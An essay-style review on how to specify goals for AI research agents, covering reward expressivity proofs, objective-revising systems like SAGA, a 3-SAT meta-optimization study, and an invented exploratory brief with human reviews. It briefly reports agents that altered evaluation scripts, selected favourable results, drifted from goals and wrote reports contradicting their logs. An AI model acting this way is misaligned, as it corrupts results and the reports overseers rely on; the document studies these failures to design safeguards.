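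In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) study the choice of what to research next, which is made before any score exists. They showed eight language models a project's goal and results with two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' step in both orders for between 45.0% and 67.5% of the 80 pairs, compared with 25% for random answers. Picking the option worded more like the project description would have scored 80%. In a small trial, ten people who saw each pair in one order chose the authors' step 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

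Trehan and Chopra wisely don't treat the authors' choice as correct, since listing future work in a paper doesn't commit anyone to doing it. Their more useful finding is that models often disagreed with the authors in the same way. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models preferred the other option in both orders, and many of these preferences were for scaling up a method or generalising it. A laboratory that let such models choose its next steps would replace the varied biases of its staff with a consistent one.

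*IdeaTaste* suggests that models' taste may be a reasonable guide to what a community finds interesting now, but a worse guide to what will work. Zhong and colleagues found that model-written proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and its motivation than on the approach and the research plan. In blind reviews, the proposals scored closest to human papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success.

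### What a reward can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If that were false, some kinds of research might be impossible to specify as reward maximisation. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of the sequences of events that behaviours produce. For each, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any "Markov" reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step.

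For example, suppose a robot walks through two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer wants it to turn the same way both times and doesn't mind which. Let the rewards be *a* for left and *b* for right in the first room, and *c* for left and *d* for right in the second. The matching totals, *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, must both exceed the mismatched totals, *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. But the two matching totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two mismatched totals, so no choice of rewards meets this condition.

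The difficulty disappears if the reward can take the earlier turn into account, or if there are two rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of fixed behaviours, apart from degenerate cases. In the example, one reward could give 1 point for left in the first room and −1 for left in the second, and the other could do the opposite. A robot that turns the same way twice scores zero on both, and any other robot scores below zero on one of them.

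*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) identifies the conditions on a person's preferences under which the reward hypothesis holds. One is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. This condition fits exploratory research poorly. A physicist in early 1820, for example, neither preferred one later account of electromagnetism to another nor was indifferent between them, because nobody had thought of either.

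These theorems leave open whether exploration can be specified. The designer of the two-room task knows exactly which behaviours are acceptable, and only the form of the reward causes the difficulty. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists, but the algorithms take the list of acceptable behaviours as input, and an explorer doesn't have that list. The theorems are also consistent with rewards that encourage exploration, as curiosity rewards do, though agents may exploit them.

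### Revising the objective during the search

An agent could start with a rough objective and improve it as results come in, as Simon's architect does. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system built around this idea. Its inner loop searches for designs that score well on the current objectives. In the outer loop, language-model agents study the results, propose new objectives and turn them into scoring programs. Scientists can take part in both the analysis and the planning, in the analysis alone, or in neither.

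One task was to design an antibiotic against the bacterium *E. coli*. The system started with objectives for potency and low toxicity, and had to avoid the structures of existing drugs. The inner loop alone raised predicted potency but produced molecules that made poor drugs. With the outer loop, the agents found that the best-scoring molecules contained too many groups that the body breaks down easily, and added a score for metabolic stability. The researchers then made 28 of the system's compounds. Four blocked more than 80% of bacterial growth at a fairly high dose when combined with a second substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four had little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. Du and colleagues present it as a starting point that needs to be more potent.

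These results show that agents can notice some of the flaws in a proxy metric. The revisions did not change the aim, which was an antibiotic against *E. coli*. To learn how much the revisions improved the laboratory results, researchers would also have to make and test compounds designed under the original objectives.

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, keep many objectives at once. Their agents write solvers for a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, in which the solver must choose true or false for each of *N* variables so as to satisfy a long list of conditions. The real aim is speed on large puzzles, but testing those is expensive, and a solver that is fast on small ones may slow down badly. The agents wrote 42 objectives, each a different estimate of quality. The system ranks every solver under each objective and combines the rankings in a weighted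 vote, where objective *i* has weight

*wᵢ* ∝ max(*τᵢ*, 0) × 0.9^(age).

Here *τᵢ* is the objective's median agreement with the other objectives, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and its age is the number of rounds since an agent wrote it. A five-round-old objective with a median agreement of 0.65 gets a weight of 0.38 before scaling, less than a new objective with a median agreement of 0.5 would get. Another agent periodically reviews the objectives and can raise or lower their weights.

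The leading solver from the original search needed less than a thirty-eighth as many steps as a tuned baseline on puzzles with 2,560 variables. The vote also caught a misleading score. An objective that extrapolated from small puzzles ranked one solver second, although nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables, while the vote ranked it 172nd. But extra runs, each starting from a solver that managed 453 variables, don't show that the vote finds better solvers:

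| How the system scored solvers | Largest puzzle solved, in variables |
|---|---|
| Vote with the reviewing agent | 1,280 |
| Vote without the reviewing agent | 905 |
| One fixed expert objective, first run | 2,560 |
| The same fixed objective, second run | 640 |

The first run with the fixed objective also produced the fastest solver. There were too few runs, and two runs with the same setup differed too much, to establish which approach is better on average.

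Zhang and colleagues also chose not to write an objective for choosing objectives, arguing that this "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level". Their own method has the same problem, because its rule of giving more weight to agreement is itself a fixed objective for choosing objectives. They concede that this rule can't distinguish a well-informed majority from one that shares similar mistakes. Shared mistakes are more likely because one model, GPT-5.2, wrote all the objectives. The reviewing agent adds another level, but it also runs on GPT-5.2.

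In practice the regress stops wherever somebody accepts a judgement that the system can't revise. Here the researchers chose the goal of solving large puzzles and judged the methods by the largest puzzle solved. Revising the levels below is still worthwhile, since mistakes there are easier to notice, but it has risks. When Zhang and colleagues tried agents with fewer restrictions, some drifted from the goal, altered the evaluation scripts or selected favourable results.

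### An exploratory brief

Ampère's case suggests that a procedure is easier to specify than a result. In the invented brief below, an agent has no score to raise. Its task is to find out how the order of the training text affects a small language model.

| Part | Instruction to the agent | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Vary the order of the text and the training settings. Leave the text and the size of the model alone. | Which files and settings changed | Whether the territory is worth exploring |
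| Budget | Use 400 half-hour runs: 20 of the standard recipe, 200 for a broad survey, 180 for repeats and follow-ups. | The number and type of runs | Which effects to follow up, and when to stop |
| Minimal criteria | Keep any effect that differs from the standard recipe by more than three standard deviations on one of 20 measurements, recurs in a fresh run, and comes with working code. Don't rank the effects. | All three criteria | Whether the measurements capture what matters, and whether two effects are really the same |
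| Anomalies | Write down a prediction before each run. Report every result that contradicts it, explained or not, and every direction you drop. | Whether each prediction came first, and whether the report includes every contradiction | Whether an anomaly is a discovery or a bug |
| Human review | Stop for review halfway through the survey, at its end, and before dropping a direction. | Whether the agent stopped | What to pursue, what else to measure, and whether to redraw the territory |

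The minimal criteria filter out most chance effects. The survey makes 200 × 20 = 4,000 comparisons. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a known spread, about 11 of these will exceed three standard deviations by chance. Each has a probability of about 0.00135 of recurring in the same direction, so repeating them once leaves an average of 0.015 false effects. The true number would be somewhat higher because 20 standard runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

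The duty to report anomalies follows Hughes and colleagues' recommendation that open-ended systems bring unexpected and possibly important results to people's attention. It also makes it easier to catch reports that contradict an agent's own records, as many did in the study of unpublished follow-up papers, because a program can compare a report with a log. A review is required before dropping a direction because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied abandoned good ideas after weak tests.

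An agent could still follow every instruction and find nothing of interest. Training a model on its text in alphabetical order would probably disturb several measurements, and the effect would recur every time, but it would be like the end points of robots that wandered outside the maze. The agent's prediction helps a little, because damage that the agent expected isn't an anomaly. But an agent rewarded for anomalies could increase its reward by predicting badly, so the brief uses anomalies only to decide what people look at.

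The list of 20 measurements is the weakest part, because whoever writes it has to guess what will matter. A new concept like Ampère's would not be on the list and could be added only if a person or the agent proposed a twenty-first measurement at a review. The reviewer therefore needs to read the raw results as well as the agent's summary.

To test such a brief, researchers could give the same model the same territory and budget under three sets of instructions: the brief, a single score to raise, and a bare request to find something interesting. A second team would then spend a fixed budget following up each set of findings, without knowing which instructions had produced them. If the findings from the brief led to no more discoveries than those from the bare request, the useful part of the specification would be the choice of territory.
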